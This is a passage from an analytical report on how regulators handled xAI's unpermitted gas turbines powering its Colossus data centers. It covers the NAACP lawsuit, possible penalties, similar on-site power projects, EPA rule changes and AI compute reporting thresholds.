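The law did not require all of this delay, though. The NAACP points out that the Clean Air Act requires no notice for a claim that someone is building a major source without a PSD permit. It could have brought its central claim at once, but it probably waited to bring all three together. No rule required the 196 days before the notice either. Neither xAI nor MDEQ had announced the temporary plant, so its opponents first had to find out what was there.

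The exemption letter is evidence that oversight lagged by choice, because a letter telling xAI that it needed a permit would have taken no longer to write. Shelby County's health department could also have ruled on the August 2024 complaint within weeks, since it was already applying an exemption. Neither place's regulator was still reviewing an application for the temporary turbines when xAI switched them on, because there was no application to review.

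MDEQ may have believed it was applying the law correctly. Rozier's *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven* reports the agency's explanation that federal requirements for "mobile" turbines don't apply to "temporary" sources. Judge Brown has since rejected the mobile-source exemption. Even if MDEQ made an honest mistake about the law, it still made a decision, which a shorter permit deadline would not have corrected.

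The law firm Greenberg Traurig distinguishes the agencies' position from enforcement discretion, in which an agency recognizes a violation but chooses not to act. MDEQ and the EPA never required xAI to seek a permit for the temporary turbines, so in their view there was no violation to enforce against. The firm also sees a dilemma for the federal government. An informal EPA position may be too weak to block a citizen suit, but opponents may be able to challenge a definite ruling in court.

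The state granted the exemption by letter, without the published draft and comment period required for a PSD permit. This was faster than issuing a permit, but it made the decision harder for residents to contest.

The two explanations are connected, because xAI wanted the exemption to avoid the long wait for a permit, and MDEQ chose to grant it. No one with the authority to reject the exemption did so for another 15 months, and the second half of that delay was mostly due to procedure.

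### Relying on the operator's description

Air regulators normally start from what the applicant tells them. In Mississippi, an applicant for a construction permit states the emission rate it expects, and the Permit Board adopts that rate or sets a stricter one. The NAACP explains in its complaint that the rate then becomes a legal limit. This gives regulators some protection, because a company that understates its emissions to get a permit is bound by the lower number.

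MDEQ's letter had no such effect. In it, MDEQ relied on xAI's stated intention to remove each turbine within 12 months, which the agency could not verify until that time had passed. The NAACP told the court that exemptions of this kind would replace the permit program "with a pinky swear".

After the letter, MDEQ learned about the plant largely from emails by xAI's consultant. Much of what the consultant wrote was accurate, but the emails gave the agency no control. On 11 December 2025, the consultant told MDEQ that nine more turbines would be on the site by 18 December. A week was not enough time to review a 50% increase in the number of turbines.

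### A state line and a small agency

The Southaven plant burns gas in Mississippi to power computers in Tennessee. MDEQ had no authority over the data center that created the demand, and Shelby County had none over the plant's exhaust, although two-thirds of the people in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most live in Tennessee.

Southaven's mayor expected the project to bring about $60 million in extra revenue for the Mississippi city, the county and the schools. The city's share in 2028 would equal almost 25% of its regular operating spending, according to Scientific American. Alderman George Payne told the magazine that any community would find such an offer hard to refuse.

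That gave local officials a reason to welcome the plant, but the state line can't be the main cause of the lag, because Colossus 1 and its turbines were on one site in one county. The regulator there had adopted much the same exemption a year earlier.

It is harder to judge how much the agencies' size mattered. The office that sent a two-paragraph letter and asked about turbine numbers only afterwards may have had too few people to press a large applicant, but it also completed PSD review of a 1.2-gigawatt plant in under seven months. Emails between EPA and MDEQ staff, quoted in the NAACP's complaint, mention the "rush to get this permit finalized" and a "directive from my upper management". The quoted passages don't show whose management this was, but they suggest that priorities set from above mattered at least as much as staffing, and that more staff might not have changed the answer in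 July 2025.

### Stopping a plant that is already running

Refusing a permit for an unbuilt plant delays the developer, but shutting down a running plant also hurts everyone who depends on it. In August 2026, xAI told the court that a sudden loss of power would do "catastrophic harms" to the company and to hundreds of millions of users, Benzinga reported. The Justice Department had argued in June that any delay in developing and training Grok would threaten national security, according to Latitude Media.

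Neither argument is necessarily exaggerated, which is why starting operations early helps a defendant so much. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction has to weigh the harm it would cause now, including harm to customers gained while the case was pending. A year earlier, nobody could have lost service from Colossus 2, because it wasn't running.

The NAACP answers that Congress has already done this weighing. It cites earlier rulings that the expense of pollution controls is a cost of doing business, and warns that letting the plant run would reward companies that build first and hope to "pay a penalty" later. Courts have discretion over injunctions, so this argument doesn't settle the matter, but the NAACP describes the incentive fairly.

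The state faced a similar problem at the end of July 2026, when it agreed to let 13 turbines stay past the 12-month limit of their exemption. The agreement cited delays in building the permanent plant, according to Scientific American. MDEQ could have insisted on the original limit, but by then that would have meant taking power from a working data center.

Memphis lost leverage in the same way over the wastewater recycling plant xAI had promised. The city never secured a binding agreement. After xAI paused the work, the city attorney, Tannera George Gibson, acknowledged that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership".

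### What the penalties could amount to

The NAACP is asking for civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Over a year:

One violation: $124,426 × 365 = $45.4 million

One violation under each of the three claims: $45.4 million × 3 = $136 million

One violation for each of 27 turbines: $45.4 million × 27 = $1.23 billion

The way the court counts violations therefore matters more than the daily rate. Counting each turbine as a separate violation best fits the claim about ordinary construction permits, because Mississippi requires one for any new stationary source. It fits the PSD claim poorly, because the 27 turbines had potential NOx emissions averaging 64 tons each, far below the 250-ton threshold for a major source. The PSD claim works only if the turbines are parts of one plant, and one plant without a PSD permit looks like one violation a day.

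If the court counts the plant as one violation, adding turbines doesn't raise the maximum daily penalty. That maximum comes to $251 per megawatt for the 495-megawatt fleet of March 2026, but only $70 per megawatt for the 1,775-megawatt fleet of July. A judge could still set a penalty closer to the maximum for the larger fleet. According to emails described by Gizmodo, xAI installed 19 turbines between late March and early May, the period in which the NAACP sued. xAI may have expected to win, but the prospect of penalties evidently didn't stop it from expanding.

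At Cleanview's rate of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, 495 megawatts could support $5 billion to $6 billion of revenue a year. The maximum penalty for a single violation equals about three days of that revenue. If the court counted each turbine as a separate violation, the maximum would be between a fifth and a quarter of a year's revenue.

The servers' loss of value alone would take up roughly half of the revenue, and the operator also has to pay for gas, staff and borrowing. The first cluster couldn't use all 495 megawatts, and xAI had no outside customer at Colossus 2 until April 2026. But chips that a company has already bought lose value whether they run or not. Waiting for a permit therefore costs the company the revenue it would give up minus the expenses it would avoid, which can be much more than its accounting profit.

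### How courts set a penalty

Courts rarely impose the maximum penalty. Some judges start from the maximum and work downward, while others start from what the violator gained and adjust that amount. The Clean Air Act requires them to consider good faith, economic gain, the size of the business, its compliance record, how long and how serious the violation was, any penalties already paid for it, and how the penalty would affect the business.

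Courts can impose far less than the maximum penalty, as one did in the ExxonMobil case in which Judge Jones later dissented. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas counted 16,386 days of violations at the company's Baytown complex, enough for a penalty of about $573 million. The judge imposed $19.95 million, or 3.5% of that, and later reduced it to $14.25 million. No rule applies this percentage to other cases, but if Judge Brown found one violation a day at Southaven from 1 August 2025 to the October ruling, 3.5% of the maximum would be about $2 million.

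Recovering the gain is meant to keep companies from profiting by breaking the law. The EPA's usual method counts the money a company saved by postponing or avoiding pollution controls, plus what it could earn on that money in the meantime. Profit from opening early is harder to prove, and at Southaven it could be much larger than those savings. At Cleanview's rate, operating the first cluster for the seven months that xAI saved by not waiting for a permit would bring in about $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion in revenue.

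A judge who accepted such a figure still could not exceed the statutory maximum. For the 455 days up to the ruling, the maximum is $57 million for one violation a day, or $170 million for three. Even if only a fifth of the revenue were profit, the gain would be larger than either amount. Unless the court counts turbines separately, the penalty may be too small to cancel xAI's gain.

This weakens the penalties as a deterrent, which is their main value to the plaintiffs, since the money goes to the Treasury. In a passage Stan quotes, Judge Brown wrote that penalties in citizen suits "redress harm to themselves", meaning the plaintiffs. A penalty can do that only if it changes how the company, or the next one, behaves. An injunction has no dollar limit, so xAI has more reason to fear it, but it becomes harder to grant as more users depend on the plant.

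### The pacing problem

Researchers who study technology and law use the term "pacing problem" for regulation that falls behind what it regulates. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used it in the subtitle of their 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. The concern is that technologies develop faster and faster while legislatures, agencies and courts do not speed up to match, leaving rules that rest on outdated assumptions or no rules at all.

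The Colossus turbines fit the pattern of technology outpacing the law only loosely. Gas turbines are an old technology with long-standing federal standards, so regulators didn't have to wait for a new law. But a company could now put up a large power plant faster than before, using rented turbines and a site that already had industrial connections.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) offers an older explanation that fits better. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time the effects are clear, too much depends on it for change to be easy. At Southaven the dependence grew within months, much as Collingridge's argument would predict, but the emissions were foreseeable. Engineers could have calculated the turbines' potential emissions from data sheets before the first one arrived, if the regulator had asked which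 models would be installed and how many. This makes the case less excusable than a true pacing problem, but also easier to prevent.

### Would faster permits have helped?

Critics of the permit system argue that slow permits push developers toward temporary turbines that are dirtier than the plant they would have built with a quick approval. If a legal route takes most of a year and each year of delay on a 500-megawatt site costs $5 billion or more in revenue, they say, companies will look for a way around it, and local officials will be tempted to help.

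The Clean Air Act gives agencies a year to decide on a PSD permit once the application is complete. For permits from 2002 to 2014, review of new power plants and refineries took more than a year on average, according to *EPA's New Source Review Program* (2015), by Art Fraas, Mike Neuner and Peter Vail for the research institute Resources for the Future. Mississippi took less time, at 201 days.

Most of the time that xAI saved with the exemption came from having applied late. The company bought the Colossus 2 warehouse on 7 March 2025, but MZX Tech didn't apply for a permit until 22 August. Suppose it had applied on the day of the purchase, for turbines that it could install as quickly as the temporary ones:

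7 March + 201 days for the permit = 24 September 2025

24 September + 79 days to install and connect the turbines = 12 December 2025

Colossus 2 would have opened 54 days later than it did, rather than seven months. At Cleanview's rate, the first cluster would have earned about $350 million to $425 million in that time. The estimate is optimistic, because MZX Tech didn't own the turbine site until July and air modeling takes time to prepare. It still shows that a developer can avoid most of the delay by treating the permit as part of the construction schedule.

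Pollution controls would not necessarily have added much delay either. According to the NAACP, the consultant told MDEQ on 6 September 2025 that catalyst systems were complete on six of the seven SMT-130 turbines. The first of those turbines had arrived 36 days earlier, and the data center didn't start using their power until October. The larger turbines had no catalysts, so installing catalysts on them could have taken longer.

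Cutting the PSD review from 201 days to 100 would have made the legal route more attractive, but a four-day exemption would still have been faster. Speeding up permits works only if regulators also stop offering a way to avoid them. Regulators could do both, because Mississippi's plan already allows a temporary facility to have one permit for several locations. A rental company could apply for one before it had a customer, and the permit could require catalysts and set emission limits. A developer could then bring in turbines within weeks and still be bound by those limits.

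Such a permit could have covered the first 27 turbines at Southaven if all of them had catalysts for both NOx and carbon monoxide. The 33 on the site by April 2026 would still have needed a full PSD review.

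## Other developers and the changes to federal air rules

xAI is unusual mainly because so much of its gas power already exists. By mid-2026 Cleanview's Thomas had found 59 US data centers whose developers planned to build their own power plants, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. That was more than a quarter of all the data center capacity planned in the country. Only about 2 gigawatts, at four projects, were running, and xAI's turbines made up 1,498 megawatts of that.

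### How much on-site gas is real

Thomas worked from permits, securities and utility filings and press releases, then checked satellite images for construction. Air permits were especially useful because they often list the turbine models, which press releases tend to leave out. Of the total capacity, 2.2% was running, 1.2% was under construction and 36% had permits. The other 60% had only been announced or was in early planning.

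xAI's share soon grew. The satellite images that Thomas published of its sites date from 13 May. By July, the 69 temporary turbines at Southaven and the 15 permanent ones at Colossus 1 had a combined capacity of about 2,020 megawatts, as much as Thomas had counted for the whole country.

Other counts also show little capacity running, but they differ on how much is planned. BloombergNEF found 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running worldwide and 114 gigawatts planned in 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the US, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, counted 74 planned gas plants of at least 100 megawatts each, totaling 143 gigawatts, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Thirty-two of them are in Texas.

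A few giant proposals can greatly change such totals. Fermi America's Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas, could need up to 11.2 gigawatts. But Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed no noticeable construction there for months, because the company had no tenant and couldn't raise the money without one.

Equipment orders suggest that the boom goes beyond announcements. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts binding orders at 75 gigawatts in September. But a developer with turbines on order may still lack gas, a permit or a tenant, and Cleanview expects only 5 to 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027. On-site gas also isn't the only quick route. Thomas reported in February 2026 that Google was building large data centers quickly without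 it.

The 32 Texas plants could emit about 20,000 tons of NOx a year if they all ran at full capacity. Southaven's temporary fleet alone emits about a tenth as much, by the lower of the two estimates.

### Virginia, Abilene and Covington

One of the other operating projects uses the same equipment as xAI. Vantage Data Centers brought eight SMT-130 turbines to a site in Virginia after the local utility said a grid connection would take many years. The turbines have supplied all of the data center's power since September 2025. Some residents live a few hundred feet away.

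OpenAI's Stargate Abilene had permits for its turbines, but they were a kind usually issued to much smaller sources. The site's developers used two types in 2024, a "permit by rule" and a "standard permit", according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. The state writes the conditions for both types in advance, for a whole class of equipment. Registration under the standard permit can take only weeks. It requires no public notice of its own because the public could comment when Texas adopted the permit in 2007, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL).

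These permits cover ten turbines, totaling 360 megawatts, and 62 diesel generators. They allow emissions of 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,000 tons of other pollutants a year. Crusoe, the developer, says the turbines are only for backup, although the permits allow continuous use. A year later the developers applied for a major-source permit for 41 more turbines. That permit will require a full review, the best available controls and public comment.

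Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that all the turbines should have been in one permit. EPA handbooks call minor permits that precede major ones "sham permits". Whether the term fits Abilene depends on what the developers intended in 2024. Their promotional material from May 2025 advertised contracts for 1.2 gigawatts by the end of that year. That makes a last-minute decision to expand unlikely, but it doesn't show what they planned when they applied for the first permits.

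The closest parallel to xAI's early start is at a data center in Covington, Georgia. VoltaGrid, which supplies temporary power to data centers, was to provide 33 gas generators totaling 90 megawatts until the site could connect to the grid. It began installing the generators without a permit, according to *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (Rives, 2026). ServerFarm, the data center's developer, had also installed 36 of its 37 diesel generators without a permit.

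A local activist photographed the site in mid-June 2026, and a drone flight followed. In July, Georgia's regulator ordered VoltaGrid to stop work and began investigating both companies. As in Memphis and Southaven, local people had to find out for themselves what was on the site. But Georgia's regulator acted within weeks, before a data center depended on the gas generators for power.

### Permits just under the threshold

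In San Antonio, Texas, a plant that can emit 50 tons of NOx a year is a major source. The threshold is lower than Southaven's 250 tons because the city's air fails the federal ozone standard. A major source there has to match the best control technology that any similar plant has used successfully, whatever it costs, and offset its emissions with cuts elsewhere in the region. VoltaGrid has a permit for 80 gas engines at a Vantage data center campus on Omicron Drive, with a NOx limit of 49.97 tons a year.

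If the engines run all year, that limit requires a very low emission rate:

80 engines × 3.31 MW × 8,760 hours = 2.32 million megawatt-hours

49.97 tons × 2,000 pounds = 99,940 pounds of NOx

99,940 pounds ÷ 2.32 million megawatt-hours = 0.043 pounds per megawatt-hour

This is about half the rate for the permanent turbines at Southaven. A company may lawfully stay below a threshold in this way if the limit is enforceable, and the plant is then called a synthetic minor source. xAI's permit for Colossus 1 works this way by requiring catalysts. The public also benefits, because the plant must be cleaner than it would otherwise be. A limit of 49.97 tons is therefore not in itself evidence of wrongdoing.

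The dispute in San Antonio is about whether the limit is enforceable. Environmental Integrity Project (2026) sent VoltaGrid and Vantage a notice of intent to sue on 22 July, on behalf of the Sierra Club and Public Citizen. The groups allege that the permit requires no pollution controls, doesn't limit running time and requires too little monitoring to show whether the plant complies. They calculate that without such conditions the engines could emit 1,430 tons of NOx a year. Staying below 50 tons would require removing 96.5% of that or running the engines for only about 306 hours a year, which is impossible for a data center's main power supply. In June VoltaGrid applied to add operating limits to the permit, but the groups consider those limits too weak.

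The groups also allege that the companies divided each campus into two sources, with one permit for Vantage's diesel generators and another for VoltaGrid's gas engines. The table lists the NOx limits in tons per year.

| Campus | Vantage's diesel generators | VoltaGrid's gas engines | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omicron Drive | 99.8 | 49.97 | 149.77 |
| Rogers Road | 99.5 | 38.72 | 138.22 |

Vantage's limits are just under 100 tons because that was the threshold when it obtained its first permits in February 2024. The EPA's reclassification of San Antonio that July lowered the threshold to 50 tons. The equipment on each campus, taken together, exceeds both thresholds.

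Under federal rules, equipment counts as one source if it belongs to the same industrial grouping, is on the same or adjacent land and is under common control. The groups have a good argument on the first two points, because the gas plants exist only to power the data centers beside them. Common control is harder to show because Vantage and VoltaGrid are separate companies, though they have publicly announced a partnership. Neither company responded to Axios's requests for comment.

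The groups also make a simpler allegation that doesn't depend on common control. They say that VoltaGrid left formaldehyde out of its totals for volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone and are also subject to the 50-ton threshold. Formaldehyde is a volatile organic compound, yet the permit for Omicron Drive lists 31.54 tons of formaldehyde and only 24.29 tons of volatile organic compounds in total. Adding the formaldehyde brings the total to 55.83 tons, and the same addition at Rogers Road gives 56.14 tons. If the groups are right, both gas plants are major sources by the permits' own figures.

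Such permits are common in Texas. Floodlight found that at least 38 data centers there had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators. More than half had estimated their NOx emissions just below the threshold that would have required public input and closer review. The Environmental Integrity Project has found developers in other states using the same strategy, according to Inside Climate News' *Environmental Groups Contest Texas Data Centers’ Air Pollution*. In August, North Carolina regulators approved two separate permits for a $10 billion data center, despite objections that it was a single source.

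The state regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, told Floodlight that it issues only permits that comply with the law. Kathryn Guerra, a former employee who now works for Public Citizen, doubts that it can enforce them. She said the agency had more than 1,400 unresolved enforcement cases and had settled only 39 in a year. The agency replied that the low number of enforcement actions reflects good compliance.

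### What the EPA is changing

Four changes that the EPA has made or considered in 2026 would help developers build on-site power. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, has defended its easing of air rules as a way to "win this race against China" in AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump’s EPA on a Mission to Ease Air Rules by 2028*. The EPA says the changes speed up permitting without weakening environmental protection.

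| EPA action | Status in early December 2026 | Would it have covered Southaven's temporary turbines? |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine "begin actual construction" (May) | Proposal, comments closed 29 June | No, only some of the groundwork |
| Leave public notice of minor permits to states (July) | Proposal, final rule expected in 2027 | No |
| Exempt off-grid plants from the Acid Rain Program (July) | Guidance in effect | Probably, but they would still need construction permits |
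| Treat portable turbines as nonroad engines | Under consideration, as reported in September | Yes, for up to 12 months |

### Building before the permit arrives

Under current rules, a developer can't lay foundations or underground pipes for a major source without a permit. The EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) would limit the ban to equipment that emits pollution. Before getting a permit, a developer could put up buildings, pour concrete pads and connect utilities, as long as the pads and buildings had no features designed specifically for the emitting equipment. The federal agenda listed fall as the target for a final rule, according to Hoodline (2026), but the EPA had not announced one by early December.

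The proposal extends a position the EPA had taken in one case. In September 2025 it agreed that the chipmaker TSMC could build the "core and shell" of a factory in Arizona before it had a permit, according to Sidley Austin's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026). Virginia issued similar guidance for minor sources in January 2026. A developer there can start constructing the building that will house the computers before it has a permit for the backup generators, as long as it doesn't lay the generators' foundations.

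Under the new definition, xAI could have prepared the ground and laid utility lines at Southaven while it waited for a permit, but it could not have installed turbines, because they emit pollution. That preparation might have saved some of the 79 days between the start of work there and the opening of Colossus 2.

The proposal could even weaken xAI's defense in similar future cases. Under the present definition, xAI can argue that installing temporary turbines doesn't count as beginning actual construction. The new definition would depend on whether the equipment emits pollution, not whether it is permanent, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes Rule to Redefine “Begin Actual Construction”* (2026). The change would take effect immediately where the EPA or a local agency applies the federal program directly, but states with their own approved programs would have to adopt it first.

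The industry supports the change mainly to save time. These permits often take a year or more and can hold up a whole project, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026). The EPA says the old rules caused uncertainty and stopped work that had no effect on emissions. It reads the Clean Air Act as requiring a permit only when construction begins on the equipment that will pollute. The developer would bear the risk that the agency later refuses the permit or demands a different design.

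The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and ten other groups argue in *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026) that this reading is illegal. The Act forbids building a "major emitting facility" without a permit, and the groups read that term to mean the whole plant. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress referred to a "pollutant emitting activity at the source", which suggests that the activity and the source are different things. The groups also note that the permit process covers more than emissions. In areas with poor air, the agency has to compare alternative sites and sizes for the plant, which is of little use once the plant is half built.

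They also have a practical objection. David Baron of Earthjustice told Inside Climate News that large investments made before a decision would make it "politically difficult" to refuse a permit. Keri Powell of the Southern Environmental Law Center said a gas plant could be almost complete except for the equipment that the permit mainly regulates. Southaven only partly supports their concern, because an unfinished plant has no users who would lose service. But a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and promised a town jobs and taxes can put a lot of pressure on a small agency.

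### Minor permits without public notice

The EPA currently requires states to notify the public and invite comments before they issue permits for minor sources. The EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), which Zeldin signed on 1 July, would let states decide whether to do so. The proposal also covers synthetic minor sources and permits by rule, according to ALL4's *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements* (2026). In a state that drops the requirement, a developer could get a permit for a plant like those in San Antonio before the neighbors knew about it.

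The change would not have helped xAI at Southaven, where the temporary turbines had no permit and the permanent plant is a major source. It might have mattered in Memphis, where Colossus 1 was permitted as a minor source. Without a federal requirement, the county might have been free to skip the April 2025 hearing.

EPA spokesperson Carolyn Holran said that states would "get to pick" their own process and that the plan would also apply to laundromats and car repair shops, according to ABC News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026). The American Petroleum Institute wrote that the Act gives regulators discretion over public participation, Rives reports. Ohio's regulator also supported the plan, although its current rules give the public 30 days to comment on every New Source Review permit. Whit Swift, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), expects states that cut back public participation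 to issue permits much faster.

Opponents answer that "minor" permits often cover plants with large local effects. A group of 193 local organizations told the EPA that communities often learn of such projects only after construction starts. Mike Koerber, a former deputy director of the EPA's air quality office, warned that people in one state could be "kept completely in the dark" while a neighboring state still required notice.

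In November 2025, Georgia's regulator posted a notice about the Covington project, as federal law required, and the notice led the activists to look into it. Public notice can also delay projects that comply with the law, which is partly why developers dislike it. Chemnick (2026) reports in *EPA proposal could sideline the public on data center permits* that environmentalists hope a public backlash will slow or stop some of these projects.

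### Off-grid plants and portable turbines

The Acid Rain Program limits sulfur dioxide and NOx from power plants. According to guidance that the EPA (2026) announced on 27 July, it covers only plants that sell electricity or have to report to the Department of Energy as generating units. The EPA concluded that a plant with no connection to the public grid meets neither condition, so the program does not cover it. A plant that connects later may have to comply.

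The Southaven plant would probably have been exempt while it supplied only Colossus 2. The grid connection that Musk announced in November might change that, depending on whether it connects the turbines or only the data center to the public grid. The exemption does not affect the NAACP's lawsuit, because construction permits come under a different part of the Clean Air Act.

The reported plan for portable turbines concerns the central issue in that lawsuit. Axios' *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026) reports that John Walke of the NRDC, who opposes the plan, said senior EPA officials had told the group about a "hasty rulemaking proposal" to treat some temporary turbines as mobile equipment. When Axios asked about the plan, the EPA neither confirmed nor denied it and pointed to its January turbine rule, which left room for such a change.

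If the EPA adopted nonroad standards for portable turbines, a developer could install hundreds of megawatts without New Source Review, much as xAI did at Southaven. The EPA has written that this could make permitting less burdensome, but it has also acknowledged concern about air quality where many temporary turbines run in one place. If the new standards required catalysts, a temporary fleet could be far cleaner than xAI's. But standards for individual turbines would not limit how many a developer could put on one site.

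Even this change would not cover everything xAI has done. The nonroad definition's 12-month limit would still apply, and 13 of the turbines at Southaven may stay longer than that. A new rule also would not normally excuse earlier violations, so the NAACP could still seek penalties for them. The plan would matter more to the next developer, because Judge Brown's October ruling against the mobile-source exemption relied on federal rules, which the EPA can change.

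### Refusals, pauses and bans

State and local resistance has grown at the same time. A Gallup poll published in May 2026 and cited by Axios found that about 70% of Americans oppose data centers in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and resources. Local opposition disrupted 75 data center projects worth an estimated $130 billion in the first three months of the year, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Rives. Disruption can mean a delay or a cancellation, so the count doesn't show how many projects residents stopped.

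State agencies have also held up some large projects. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a Stargate site with a planned 2.45-gigawatt power plant, so the site will probably miss its 2027 opening date, according to Thomas. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant. Nebius is due to deliver computing capacity to Microsoft in nine stages, and seven depend on that plant.

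Outright bans are rarer and legally less certain. San Marcos, Texas, has banned data centers, the Texas Tribune reported in July 2026. Several Texas counties tried temporary pauses but dropped them, in some cases after legal threats from the industry. New York Governor Kathy Hochul's data center pause had worried the industry by mid-July, according to an E&E News headline.

Residents are also turning to utility regulators. In Covington, local groups argue that VoltaGrid would operate as an energy provider and so needs approval from Georgia's utility commission as well as an air permit. VoltaGrid disagrees, and the commission has set a hearing for 9 December. Utility regulators in South Carolina rejected a similar appeal in August. According to Cleanview, the US Senate has opened an inquiry into many of the companies in Cleanview's first survey of on-site power.

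Some of the political response to data centers could lead to more on-site gas generation. Many voters worry that data centers will raise their electricity bills, and President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge commits companies to "build, bring, or buy" the energy they need. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas plans to propose in 2027 that new data centers add generation to support the state's grid. Many developers could meet such a requirement most quickly by installing gas turbines or engines.

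## What the case shows about overseeing frontier AI training

Agencies and utilities in two states have decided what xAI's turbines may emit, how much grid power the clusters may draw and where a wastewater plant could go. None of the conditions they have made public concerns what the computers do. The agencies had no power to set such conditions, and an air regulator, for example, can't refuse a permit because it has doubts about an AI model.

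TVA came closest to influencing the computing, because its demand response program can require xAI to cut its power use. What the computers were used for became an issue in the federal lawsuit, where the government cited the military's reliance on Grok as a reason to let the turbines run.

The fight over the turbines is evidence of how public bodies behave when a developer builds faster than they make decisions, but it never tested an AI rule. Its relevance to AI oversight depends on what an AI regulator would have known about the clusters, and when.

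### The AI rule in force when Colossus 1 opened

One US rule covered large AI clusters in September 2024. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that developed the most powerful models, and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster. Cluster holders had to disclose a cluster's "existence and location" and its total computing power, according to the order's text as quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. Initially, a cluster qualified if it was in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

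By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. In an 8-bit format, which stores numbers less precisely, it can perform twice as many. For 100,000 chips:

16-bit: 100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 9.89 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

8-bit: 100,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ = 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second

Colossus 1 was about 1% below the threshold by one count and almost double it by the other. The second count fits the order better, because the order referred to the theoretical maximum and accepted any integer or floating-point operations used for training. On that reading, xAI had to report the cluster, but a company that preferred not to report could have argued for the first count. The cluster clearly met the network speed requirement, since xAI reported a speed for each GPU more than three times the order's minimum.

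The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which generally keeps such information confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI filed a report. Even a complete report would have contained little that Musk had not already announced, but the government could have checked the answers and asked for more.

On 9 September 2024, a week after Colossus 1 was reportedly complete, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirements (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that the rule would have raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits a second. It would still have covered Colossus. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have had to report every quarter, include their plans for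 the next six months and then answer follow-up questions.

That schedule could have kept up with xAI. Suppose a company started work on a site the day after a quarterly report. The next report would be due about 92 days later, and a build as fast as Colossus 1's would still have 39 days to run:

131 days − 92 days = 39 days

In practice the notice would probably have been longer, because xAI was in talks with Memphis by 3 March 2024, about six months before the cluster was complete. The rule would have informed the government but given it no power to stop the project.

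President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized the rule. Colossus 1 got its 200,000th chip 28 days later. By then, its capacity was well above 10²⁰ operations a second in either number format.

### How quickly a cluster reaches the training thresholds

California and the European Union now impose duties on AI developers, but those duties had not begun when Colossus 1 opened. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a month before xAI finished the cluster, but its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

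Both laws use the total number of operations that go into training a model, not the speed of the machine. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the EU's is 10²⁵. Chips achieve only a fraction of their theoretical speed during training. At 40% utilization, in the 16-bit format:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁹) = 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days

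10²⁵ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁹) = 253,000 seconds, or about 3 days

Colossus 2 is far faster. Epoch AI has raised its estimate of the site to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of IT power, both the highest of any AI data center it knows of. The table applies the same 40% to both clusters.

| Training threshold | 100,000 H100s (Colossus 1, September 2024) | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents (Colossus 2, latest estimate) |
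|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | 2.9 days | 4.8 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations (California) | 29 days | 2 days |

The last column gives minimum times, because it assumes that one training run uses the whole site. Several companies share Colossus 2, and there is no public evidence that any of them has used all of it at once.

In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But it doesn't have to tell the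 state that a training run has begun, so the start of the 29 days doesn't trigger a reporting deadline.

The EU does set a deadline. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after learning that it will. The EU presumes that a model above that level poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

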